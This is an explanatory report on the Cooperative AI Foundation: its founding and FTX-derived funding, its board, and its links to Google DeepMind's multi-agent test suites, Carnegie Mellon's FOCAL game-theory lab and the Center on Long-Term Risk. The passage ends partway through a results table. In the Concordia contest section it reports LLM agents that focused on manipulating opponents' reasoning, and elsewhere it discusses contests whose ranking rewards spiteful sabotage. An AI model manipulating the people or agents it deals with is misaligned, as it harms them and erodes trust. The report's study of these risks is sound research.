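# The Cooperative AI Foundation and its ties to Google DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon's FOCAL and the Center on Long-Term Risk

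## How the Cooperative AI Foundation was set up and who paid for it

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a British charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. Its founders announced it in May 2021 with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The nonprofit was called the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) until July 2022, and then Polaris Ventures.

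Three research groups have close ties to the foundation. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trains and tests AI agents in simulated societies. The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, directed by Vincent Conitzer, develops game theory for agents that differ from people in ways that matter to strategy. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity, works to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) and studies severe conflict between AI systems as one possible cause.

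CAIF makes research grants, supports doctoral students, and runs summer schools and retreats. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), it had an average of six employees that year. It received a little over 350 grant applications and funded three, for £657,000 in total, and chose 16 PhD fellows from 150 applicants, eight of them with full funding. It also took part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and pressed for the code to cover risks from many AI systems interacting. The results of this work are hard to judge so far. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, wrote for the foundation that many of the projects it had funded were still unfinished.

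### The kind of problem CAIF funds

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) calls its subject cooperative intelligence, meaning the skills needed to promote cooperation between people, machines and organisations. CAIF acknowledges on its website that researchers have not yet fully defined these skills. They matter most in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

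Suppose two companies, A and B, each run a software agent on a shared network. Each agent can limit its traffic (cooperate) or take all the capacity it can get (defect). In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two agents that each pursue their own payoff therefore get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, which is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Mutual defection is the game's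 only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

Playing this game more skillfully does not help, since defecting is already the best reply, so something about the game has to change. A promise to cooperate does not alone change the payoffs. With a fine of 3 points for every defection, defecting yields 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, so cooperating is better in both cases.

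Repeating the game can also sustain cooperation. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability p, and each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. If neither defects, each gets an average total of 3/(1 − p). An agent that defects at once gets 5, then 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating yields at least as much when p is ½ or more. But constant defection by both agents is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so agents that learn by trial and error may settle into either pattern.

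The skills that help agents out of such traps can also do damage. An agent that understands its counterpart well can find a deal that suits both or deceive it, and an agent that can commit to a promise can usually commit to a threat. CAIF therefore aims for differential progress, which means making faster progress on skills that raise everyone's welfare than on skills equally useful for deceit or coercion. Researchers in the field disagree about which skills belong in each category, and the question comes up in the work of all three groups.

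### Two papers and a commitment of $15 million

The foundation grew out of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda that Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Oxford, published in December 2020 with seven co-authors who had posts at DeepMind: Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. The paper gathered scattered work from machine learning, game theory and the social sciences into one proposed field. It sorted the skills that cooperation requires into four groups: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and rules. In the network example, the fine is an institution, and a binding promise to limit traffic would be a commitment.

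On 4 May 2021, Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel published a shorter piece in *Nature* for a general scientific audience. Their new co-authors were Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground* made the case for the field and announced the foundation, which could pay people to work on the research questions set out in the December paper.

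In its announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation called itself a "forthcoming charitable entity" and named five prospective trustees. Three of them, Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz, had defined the field and signed the *Nature* piece. The other two were Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and led the new AI company Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly, a co-founder of the foundation's Swiss donor.

In the same announcement, CERR described itself as a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. According to the edit history of a wiki page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, CERR had around $350 million in equity in late May 2021, mostly in assets it could not sell quickly. By that figure, its commitment to CAIF was about 4% of its equity.

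Hadfield's and Dafoe's terms as trustees began on 30 June 2021, but the foundation did not join the register of charities until December 2022, according to OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists income of £2.42 million and spending of about £91,500 for 2022. Spending rose to £2.35 million in 2023.

### CLR's part in the founding

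The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did much of the work in between. It gave the fullest account in its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, where it wrote that it had begun advising CERR on grants and that CERR made the $15 million commitment based in part on its recommendations. Three CLR employees then formed a transition team to set up the foundation. For 2022, CLR's operations staff also took on finding a long-term arrangement for running CAIF's operations.

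Lewis Hammond, a doctoral student at Oxford, joined the transition team later in 2021. He had been one of the fourteen fellows in CLR's summer research programme that year. He later became CAIF's research director and still held that post in September 2026.

The annual review also asks for donations, which gave CLR a reason to stress its own influence, and "in part" leaves unclear how much its advice influenced CERR. The secondment of staff is more certain. CLR was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but acknowledged that it had made no progress on comparing causes systematically and had usually looked into opportunities that it "learned about through our existing network". CAIF fits that description, since CLR was itself researching cooperative AI and counted the field's growth among its successes for the year.

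Donnelly also chaired CLR's board in 2021, and that board decided the charity's leadership and structure. CLR depended on CERR's money too. It credited its good financial position mainly to CERR's support and warned that it might face "serious difficulties" without it. CLR therefore recommended that CERR, which paid for much of its work, make a large grant, and Donnelly helped to govern CLR, CERR and the future recipient. The organisations published these ties themselves, and an adviser without connections might have been hard to find in a field with so few specialists. Still, nobody outside this group appears to have tested the case for the grant before CERR made it.

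CLR's list of investments and grants that CERR had made partly on CLR's advice also included the $3 million that established FOCAL and an investment in Anthropic. The Anthropic investment gave CERR, CAIF's funder, a financial stake in a company led by one of CAIF's prospective trustees.

### The FTX tokens behind the money

CERR's wealth came largely from cryptocurrency. Donnelly had been an early employee of the trading firm Alameda Research and then chief of staff at FTX, the exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, which collapsed in November 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported on his charity in February 2023, and the American Bankruptcy Institute summarised the story in *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*.

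When FTX launched in 2019, it created a digital token, FTT, and let early employees buy tokens for 5 cents each, weeks before public trading opened at $1. At Donnelly's request, FTX converted $562,000 of his salary into about 11.2 million tokens and sent them as a grant to the Swiss charity he had co-founded. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX.

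At the opening price of $1, the tokens were worth about $11.2 million, twenty times what Donnelly had given up in salary. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* puts the proceeds much higher, at $150 million. That is more than $13 a token, so if the figure is right, the charity must have sold many of its tokens later at far higher prices. CryptoPotato, also drawing on the Journal's report, wrote that most of the charity's wealth came from this one transfer. No public document traces money from a token sale to CAIF. But the donor that committed the $15 million owed most of its wealth to FTT, so it is reasonable to conclude that much of CAIF's early funding came from those tokens.

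Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, disputed any suggestion of wrongdoing. In *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from his law firm, Mintz, he said that the tokens replaced unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds", and that nobody had accused his client of misconduct. The source of the money matters legally because the managers of the bankrupt company asked many nonprofits to return donations that had come from FTX, and a company's gift is more open to that kind of demand than an employee's gift of his own pay. Halperin's argument is weaker on price, since the wages bought so many tokens only through a discount that FTX reserved for insiders. But a new exchange's token might have failed at launch, and an employee who took it in place of salary bore that risk.

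The charity was a creditor of FTX too. CryptoSlate reported that it had about $30 million in a frozen account on the exchange and was trying to get the money out. It is unclear how that claim ended. In October 2024 the court approved a repayment plan under which creditors would receive up to $16.5 billion, but the judge valued FTT at zero, as DL News reported in *Bitcoin's price fell as FTX's plan to pay $16bn to creditors*. The charity would therefore have had a claim to repayment for any cash or other coins in the account, but any FTT would have been worthless.

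A later case shows that the argument from wages can succeed in court. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026), a bankruptcy judge ruled in January 2026 that another former employee, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, could direct $650,000 of bonus pay to a nonprofit. The trust that recovers money for FTX's creditors appealed. Rheingans-Yoo's bonus was still unpaid, whereas Donnelly's tokens had reached his charity years before the collapse.

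It is unclear whether anyone has ever made a claim against CAIF over the FTX money. The foundation mentioned no such claim in its audited accounts for 2024 and set nothing aside for one. Those accounts cover only that year, so someone could have made and dropped a claim earlier, or made one later.

### Who runs and pays for CAIF now

Amodei resigned from the board on 1 March 2025. Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, replaced Dafoe as chair on 15 May. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, became a trustee the same day. Donnelly left on 6 June, and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, joined that day, so the funder's side kept a seat. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind joined in October. As of May 2026, the register showed five trustees: Hadfield, Dafoe, Graepel, Tang and Clifton. It no longer included Horvitz, although CAIF's website still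 listed him.

CAIF had no chief executive in its first five years. David Norman, the managing director, and Hammond, the research director, led the staff together. In September 2026 the foundation named Brigit Goebelbecker as its first chief executive, to start in October. She came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, where she had worked on strategy for two years (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

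Goebelbecker's job includes finding other donors, because practically all of CAIF's income in 2024 came from one source, Macroscopic Ventures. In its job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), CAIF asked for someone to build "a diversified funding base". Its accounts for 2024 show income of £2,368,177, of which £2,360,012 was grants. CAIF did not break the grants down by donor, but it reported $3.0 million from Macroscopic Ventures as that year's part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. That is roughly £2.35 million at the average exchange rate for 2024, about $1.28 to the pound.

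CAIF's reserves reduce that dependence somewhat. It ended the year with £2.72 million, enough for about nineteen months at its 2024 rate of spending and far above the £150,000 its own policy requires. It could survive for a while without its donor, though hardly for long at its present size. Macroscopic seems in no danger of running short. It gave away around $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, and it describes a budget of up to $100 million a year for grants and investments on its Idealist profile page, *Macroscopic Ventures*. It invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, and if it has kept those shares, they are probably now worth more than anything it has left from FTX.

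CAIF's trustees decide on every grant above £50,000 after a committee that includes outside advisers makes a recommendation, so the funder's representative has one vote among several on these grants. The payments for 2024 show no sign of money going to the funder's other beneficiaries. Neither CLR nor Carnegie Mellon received anything, and the largest payments went to the University of Michigan (£276,001), the University of Washington (£233,416) and Harvard (£169,401). CAIF also reported no related-party transactions for the year, although Donnelly, the funder's co-founder, was a trustee throughout. Under British accounting rules, whether the funder's donations count as related-party transactions depends on who controlled or managed the funder at the time, and Donnelly's role as co-founder is not enough to establish that.

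## Google DeepMind: training and testing agents in simulated societies

The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of its grants up to December 2024 includes none to Google DeepMind. One grant was shared by Natasha Jaques as a professor at the University of Washington, though she also works at DeepMind. The company is tied to the foundation mainly through people, free software and, since June 2026, a joint research fund.

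### Cooperation as a social ability

DeepMind's multi-agent researchers regard cooperation as a social ability that agents acquire among other agents. If they are right, developers have to train and measure it in populations. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) state this view most boldly in *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative*. Joel Leibo, a DeepMind scientist behind much of the work described below, is one of the paper's five authors.

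Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers usually train AI as if the world were a fixed source of feedback. An agent trained this way learns what worked in the past, but that becomes less reliable once a company releases the agent and people and other agents respond to it. On a shared network, for example, an agent trained on old traffic records might learn that capacity is free at night and take all of it. When every company runs such an agent, the network fills up at night and what the agents learned is no longer true. Trivedi and colleagues call this the "self-undermining property of unilateral optimization". They want developers to test agents against partners that adapt, and to design institutions along with the agents.

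Even a very capable agent may need experience with other agents to predict how they will respond. Prediction without that experience works best when there is only one sensible outcome. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs alone do not determine whether the other agents will cooperate or defect. That depends on their habits, which an agent has to learn from them.

The approach goes back to 2017, when Leibo, Thore Graepel and three DeepMind colleagues published *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They modelled social dilemmas as games that play out over time, so agents had to learn whole patterns of behaviour by trial and error rather than make the single choice between cooperating and defecting that game theorists often study. In their game Gathering, two agents collected apples that grew back, and each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the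 other from the game. Firing earned no reward in itself. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but they learned to fire more often when apples grew back slowly, because removing a rival left more for the shooter.

Graepel joined CAIF's board in October 2025, soon after returning to DeepMind from the biotechnology company Altos Labs. He leads a DeepMind team working on "post-AGI futures", according to *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025). Allan Dafoe, a founding trustee, now works at DeepMind too, so the company employs two of the five trustees. Leibo and Edward Hughes are advisers. CAIF's website listed all four as DeepMind staff in May 2026, but the page's list of trustees was out of date, so some job titles may be too.

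### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

Agents that train together can develop habits that work only with each other. Melting Pot, a free test suite that Leibo, Graepel and eight colleagues released in 2021, measures how well agents cope with partners they have never met. A test has four steps:

1. The developer trains a population of agents in a "substrate", a small two-dimensional world with its own map and rules.
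2. The testers put the trained agents into that world with a "background population" of other agents, which they prepared in advance and the developer has not seen.
3. They vary the mix. In some scenarios the developer's agents are residents, a majority that receives a few strangers. In others they are visitors, a minority among strangers who have their own ways of doing things.
4. The score is the average reward of the developer's agents. What the background agents earn does not count.

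*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) shows that agents that do better among familiar partners can do worse among strangers. In one substrate, agents pick apples from an orchard that stops growing back if they strip it. When one standard algorithm trained agents to maximise their own reward, they got about 16 points each among themselves, fewer than agents moving at random (30). When the same algorithm trained agents on the group's shared reward, they were far more restrained and got about 51. In one of the scenarios with strangers, however, the restrained agents got only 5.5 points and the selfish ones 16.7.

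CAIF paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $134,175 to run a contest on Melting Pot at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine learning conference. Dylan Hadfield-Menell held the grant. The foundation reports that 117 teams made 672 submissions and competed for $10,000 in prizes. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of teams at 23, perhaps because it includes only those that reached the final evaluation. Each team could enter up to three populations of agents in that evaluation, and the organisers ran them in 51 new scenarios.

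The winning team had written its agents' behaviour by hand for particular substrates. The team knew these worlds in advance, though not the strangers in them, so it could plan what to do in each one.

Tešić and colleagues then asked whether the other high scorers had cooperated well. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it required, such as reciprocity or following conventions, and the analysis kept seven of the sixteen labels. For each entry, a statistical model estimated an ability at each skill and a "base chance" of doing well when a skill was not needed. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one for each skill. Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario requires that skill and the base chance if it does not. Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.5 at reciprocity. Its expected score is 0.95⁷, or about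 0.70, in a scenario that requires none of the seven skills, and 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.37, in one that requires only reciprocity.

The high-scoring entries had high base chances, while some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues concluded that the leaders had probably gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no extra reward. Their estimates for individual skills are uncertain because some labels applied to only a few scenarios. But the broad pattern fits the hand-written winner, and it is a serious problem for a contest meant to measure cooperation. Two insiders, Leibo and the contest organiser Rakshit Trivedi, co-wrote the critique.

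### Concordia and the 2024 contest

Concordia, a later piece of free DeepMind software, runs the test in ordinary language. Each LLM agent plays a character with its own memories and personality. Another language model acts as the "game master", like the narrator in a tabletop role-playing game. Each round, the game master describes to each agent what its character sees, and the agent writes what the character tries to do. The game master then decides what happens and tells the affected characters. At the end, the software scores each agent based on what happened.

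CAIF and DeepMind sponsored a contest on Concordia at NeurIPS 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that it drew 197 participants and that 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same model, Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so that richer teams could not win by buying a better one. The teams wrote only the code around the model, which determined, for example, what the agent remembered and what it considered before acting.

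In the five settings, merchants haggled over fruit, friends tried to agree on a pub, workers decided whether to strike, the elders of two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants played the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding gains that others shared. They added some uncooperative partners to see whether agents would notice when there was nothing to gain. For the final evaluation, they changed the time, place, partners and number of players to create 14 scenarios that no team had seen.

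The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents were clearly better than the organisers' baseline, the "rational agent". Scores fell by ten to twenty percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Agents also lost sight of their goals and made selfish choices.

Some of this was due to the model, Gemma 2, which was small even in 2024 and at times produced nothing relevant, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which suggests that they had tuned the agents to the practice set. This result may stay relevant longer than the scores, because developers could do the same with a stronger model.

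Persuasion was the skill that most distinguished the best agents from the baseline. That is awkward for CAIF's aim of differential progress, because persuasion can serve deceit as well as cooperation. In a survey after the contest, some participants described agents that focused on "manipulating opponent reasoning". The organisers' defence rests on the contest's design, in which a merchant who talks a partner into a deal that benefits both has cooperated. But this defence holds only to the extent that the scenarios tie one agent's score to the other's gain.

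The paper links all the organisations in this account. Of the 18 organisers named as its lead authors, seven gave Google DeepMind as an affiliation and three gave CAIF: Chandler Smith, Lewis Hammond and Jesse Clifton. Clifton, who has since become a trustee, also gave the Center on Long-Term Risk. The only people listed from Carnegie Mellon are two contestants, Bain McHale and Shamika Dhuri.

Both contests tested finished agents, but Hughes has also studied how cooperation develops over generations, in a project with Aron Vallinder. Hughes mentored Vallinder, who was a fellow on a programme track that CAIF supports, according to CAIF's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025). In their paper *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents took turns giving away part of their resources, and each recipient got double what the donor gave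 up. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and newcomers could learn from their strategies. Populations running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up with more resources than those running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Whether ranked contests reward spite

The way a contest awards prizes can undermine cooperation, as Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon explained in a July 2026 Cooperative AI Foundation blog post, *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Suppose one entrant has 500 points, another has 520, and the first can make the second lose 100 points without being noticed. If prizes are proportional to points, the first entrant has no reason to do this. If prizes depend on rank, the first entrant moves up a place by doing it, and would even give up a few of its own points for the chance. Rewarding rank therefore creates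 an incentive for spite, which CLR studies as a possible cause of conflict between AI systems.

Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants into two groups at random. Each entrant plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own. It never plays against anyone it is ranked against, so it gains nothing by hurting an opponent.

Splitting the entrants into two groups gives less information about each one. In an ordinary tournament with 40 entrants, each plays 39 opponents. With two groups of 20, each plays only the 20 in the other group. (Oesterheld's post gives 19, but that is the number of rivals within an entrant's own group.) If opponents vary independently, the random error in an entrant's average score grows by a factor of √(39/20), or about 1.4. Outsiders could also combine the two rankings into one, which would bring the old incentive back. Oesterheld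 therefore suggests that organisers might publish less about the scores.

The objection does not apply to the 2023 contest, because entries played with background agents that the organisers had supplied and could not lower a rival's score. The same is true of the first stage of the 2024 contest. The organisers ranked the agents by Elo, a chess rating system that compares competitors two at a time, but they compared how well each agent had done among the organisers' characters.

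In the last stage of the 2024 contest, unlike the earlier stages, the best agents played with each other and the organisers ranked them against those same opponents. Smith and colleagues give the number of finalists as five in some places and six in others, apparently because the final table contains five submissions and the rational-agent baseline. With so few players, almost any opponent is a rival for first place, so Oesterheld's argument applies fully here. His remedy would work badly, however, because splitting the finalists into groups of two and three would leave each with at most three opponents.

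There is no evidence that any finalist played spitefully. Agents had to qualify in a stage where spite earned nothing, and refusing a good deal usually leaves both sides worse off. But in the final, the agent that came first in the earlier stage fell to last on Elo, below the baseline, and the one that came fourth won. The new partners or noise may explain these changes, but the rankings don't rule out spite as a small factor.

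### The $10 million fund

In June 2026, CAIF and DeepMind, which had previously run contests together, began funding research together. With Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, they offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of many interacting agents. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the fund. The $10 million maximum is about twelve times what CAIF awarded in new research grants in 2024.

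The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) sets out four areas:

- Realistic test environments, such as simulated markets in which agents from different companies trade.
- The science of agent networks, including how groups of agents come to have abilities or failures that no single agent has.
- Stress tests of the systems that agents use to identify themselves, build a reputation and make commitments.
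- Methods for monitoring groups of agents in use and limiting the harm they do.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for smaller projects and up to $1 million for larger ones. Companies may join a project but cannot lead it.

Schmidt Sciences manages the process. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), the parties supporting the call consider applications jointly, and whichever party funds a project may attach its own conditions. The published terms do not specify how much money each party contributes or how much influence it has over the decisions. Applications closed in August, and awards were due in the autumn. The foundation had not announced any on its blog by late October.

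### DeepMind's influence on CAIF

Google develops and sells AI agents. It would benefit more from safety research that assumes agents will spread and helps that happen smoothly than from research on whether to limit their spread. It employs two of CAIF's five trustees and has a part in a fund much larger than CAIF's own annual grants, so it can influence which kind of research gets done.

Parts of the call would suit the company. The full agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), favours strengthening existing systems for agent interaction over replacing them. Its example of an existing protocol is A2A, which Google launched in 2025. The agenda also excludes purely policy-oriented research and technical work on unequal access to agents and the concentration of power.

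Each of these choices has an innocent explanation. Protocols that many companies already use are hard to displace, charities face legal limits on lobbying, and $10 million cannot pay for everything. The agenda also criticises current protocols for putting usefulness before security, and it excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, even at cooperating. A company looking for cheap product research would have wanted that work most.

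The case for DeepMind's involvement rests on its expertise and access. Its researchers built both test suites and released them for free, which a charity as small as CAIF could hardly have done. The fund requires applicants to study the most advanced models under realistic conditions, where a developer's experience is useful. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), DeepMind argued that no laboratory can solve the problem alone and that safety standards need a diverse research community. That is a reasonable argument for funding outside researchers, but it does not settle who should choose them.

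There is little sign so far that the company has skewed results in its favour. Leibo co-authored an analysis that exposed the weaknesses of a Melting Pot contest, and Hughes co-authored a study in which a competitor's model cooperated better than Google's. The company is more likely to influence which questions researchers study. That is harder to detect, because projects that nobody funds, or that nobody proposes because the call for proposals excludes them, leave no results to examine.

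CAIF has some protection from Google's influence because DeepMind's staff are a minority on the board, the chair works at a university, and the new chief executive came from government. Funding from Macroscopic Ventures has also meant that the foundation has not needed Google's money, though this protection will weaken if it turns to AI developers in its search for other donors. The partners could make the joint fund easier to judge by publishing who paid for each project and which decisions DeepMind's staff took part in.

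## Carnegie Mellon's FOCAL: game theory for agents unlike people

DeepMind's researchers want AI agents to learn cooperation much as people do, through experience with others. Vincent Conitzer, FOCAL's director, sees more promise in the ways agents differ from people. A company can copy an agent, show its code to others, run it in a simulation or erase its memory, none of which it can do with a human negotiator. Conitzer argues that designers could use these differences to achieve cooperation that people cannot. Game theorists developed their ideas with human players in mind, so he thinks the theory needs new foundations first.

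In *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, the summary of a seminar he gave for CAIF in January 2022, Conitzer (2022) wrote that researchers often overlook this approach because they model AI agents on themselves. The slides for a talk with the same title as the seminar, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, include an example of the problem he wants to solve. Two agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100, in steps of 10. The worse part determines the quality of the whole. Both agents care mainly about the overall quality, but each does slightly better if its own part is the worse one. If both choose 100, each gets 111 points. If one drops to 90, it gets 112 and its partner gets 90. The partner's best reply is then 80, and so on down to 0, the only equilibrium, where each agent gets 11.

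Both agents in this example have almost the same goals as their owners, and the result is still terrible. In a talk called *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) concluded that "aligning individual AI systems is not enough". He also described a real case in which two Amazon booksellers used simple pricing programs. One set its price just below the competitor's, and the other charged about 1.27 times the competitor's price. Each cycle raised both prices by about a quarter, until a book about flies was priced at $24 million.

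### Agents that can read each other's code

Conitzer's simplest remedy is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate. If a company rewrites its copy to defect, the other copy defects too, so the company gains nothing.

The program is fragile, because two equally cooperative programs would defect against each other if they differed by a comma. Caspar Oesterheld, now FOCAL's assistant director, proposed a more robust one in 2018. With a small probability ε it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it, and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulated programs cooperates by chance. Each program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. In Conitzer's version of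 the dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A program that always defects would average 1 + 2ε against Oesterheld's, which is less than 2 as long as ε is below ½.

Software can also raise questions about probability that people seldom face. Suppose half of all drivers are good and make one serious error each, while the other half are bad and make two each. A car's software takes over at each error but keeps no record of it. Philosophers disagree about whether the software should then put the chance that the driver is good at one half, because half of drivers are good, or at one third, because good drivers make a third of the errors. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), a paper with the same title as the talk, Conitzer and Oesterheld proposed a research agenda on the game theory of such agents.

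### The lab's money and people

FOCAL started with $3.5 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gave it $500,000 for 2021 to 2025, and CERR gave $3 million, according to CAIF's *Announcements*. CAIF's money came from CERR, its founding donor, so in effect one donor paid for everything. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which had advised CERR on its grant, wrote that it had also helped set up the lab.

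This was CAIF's first major grant, and it fits poorly with one of the foundation's own criteria, which is whether the work is likely to happen anyway. CERR was providing six times as much, so the lab would probably have opened without CAIF's half million, although the extra money may have let it hire more researchers and run more workshops.

Papers from the lab since then acknowledge funding from CAIF, Macroscopic Ventures (CERR's present name) and a fund belonging to Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but don't give amounts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's (2025) list of recent grants, published in July 2025, includes no second grant to FOCAL, but it omits four grants from that year. CAIF also supports some of the lab's students directly. Emanuel Tewolde, who led the experiments described below, has a CAIF PhD fellowship.

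Oesterheld is the lab's closest link to CLR. He worked there as a researcher from 2016 to 2018, and the charity's grant fund gave him a scholarship for graduate study in 2021. He still advises CLR and mentors its summer fellows, according to its *Team* page.

### Cooperation between agents that know how alike they are

Companies rarely let rivals read their code, and a large neural network is too big for another of the same size to take in as input. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Roger Grosse, Conitzer and Jakob Foerster showed that agents can cooperate without reading each other's code if each sees just a single number that measures how different the other is from itself.

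In a variant of the network example from the start, a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5. Mutual cooperation still gives each side 3, mutual defection gives each side 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each company gives its agent a threshold. The agent observes the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is no higher than its own threshold.

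If both companies choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the total never exceeds 1. Both agents always cooperate and get 3. Now suppose A tries to gain by lowering its threshold to 0.8, which creates a gap of 0.2:

- A's agent cooperates only if the error is 0.6 or less, so it defects 40% of the time. Each defection gains A 1 point, or 0.4 on average.
- B's agent cooperates only if the error is 0.8 or less, so it defects 20% of the time. Each defection costs A 3 points, or 0.6 on average.

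A gets 2.8 instead of 3. Raising the threshold does not help either, since it also creates a gap and makes B's agent defect more often. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

More generally, suppose mutual cooperation gives each side G points and defecting always gains an agent 1 point. If A lowers its threshold by a small amount d, its own agent defects with probability 2d and B's with probability d. A's payoff changes by 2d − Gd, so A gains nothing by lowering its threshold if G is 2 or more. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as is any shared threshold between 0 and 1, which produces partial cooperation.

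The result depends on how tempting it is to defect. If a lone defector gets 5, as in the network example at the start, A gets 3.12 by lowering its threshold to 0.8, and full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. A different measure of similarity could restore it. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with the right measure, one number can support any outcome that is better for each player than what it could guarantee itself, and that full access to the other player's code supports no outcomes beyond these.

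They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way in a more complex version of the game. Networks that only learned to play against each other generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, the networks first practised cooperating with copies of themselves and defecting against random opponents. They cooperated almost fully after this practice, but less as they went on learning. They still reached partial cooperation in 26 runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. CLR provided computing power for the work.

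### CoopEval: four ways to make cooperation pay

FOCAL's largest experiment on language models uses more familiar tools. In *CoopEval*, a joint project with researchers in Toronto, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so companies have since released stronger ones. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions in four dilemmas:

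- the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in Conitzer's version;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other, as in the quality example;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns;
- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot.

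Without a mechanism to support cooperation, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The researchers then added four kinds of mechanism. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after a simulation in which better-scoring models became more common.

| Mechanism | What changes | Average score | After selection |
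|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
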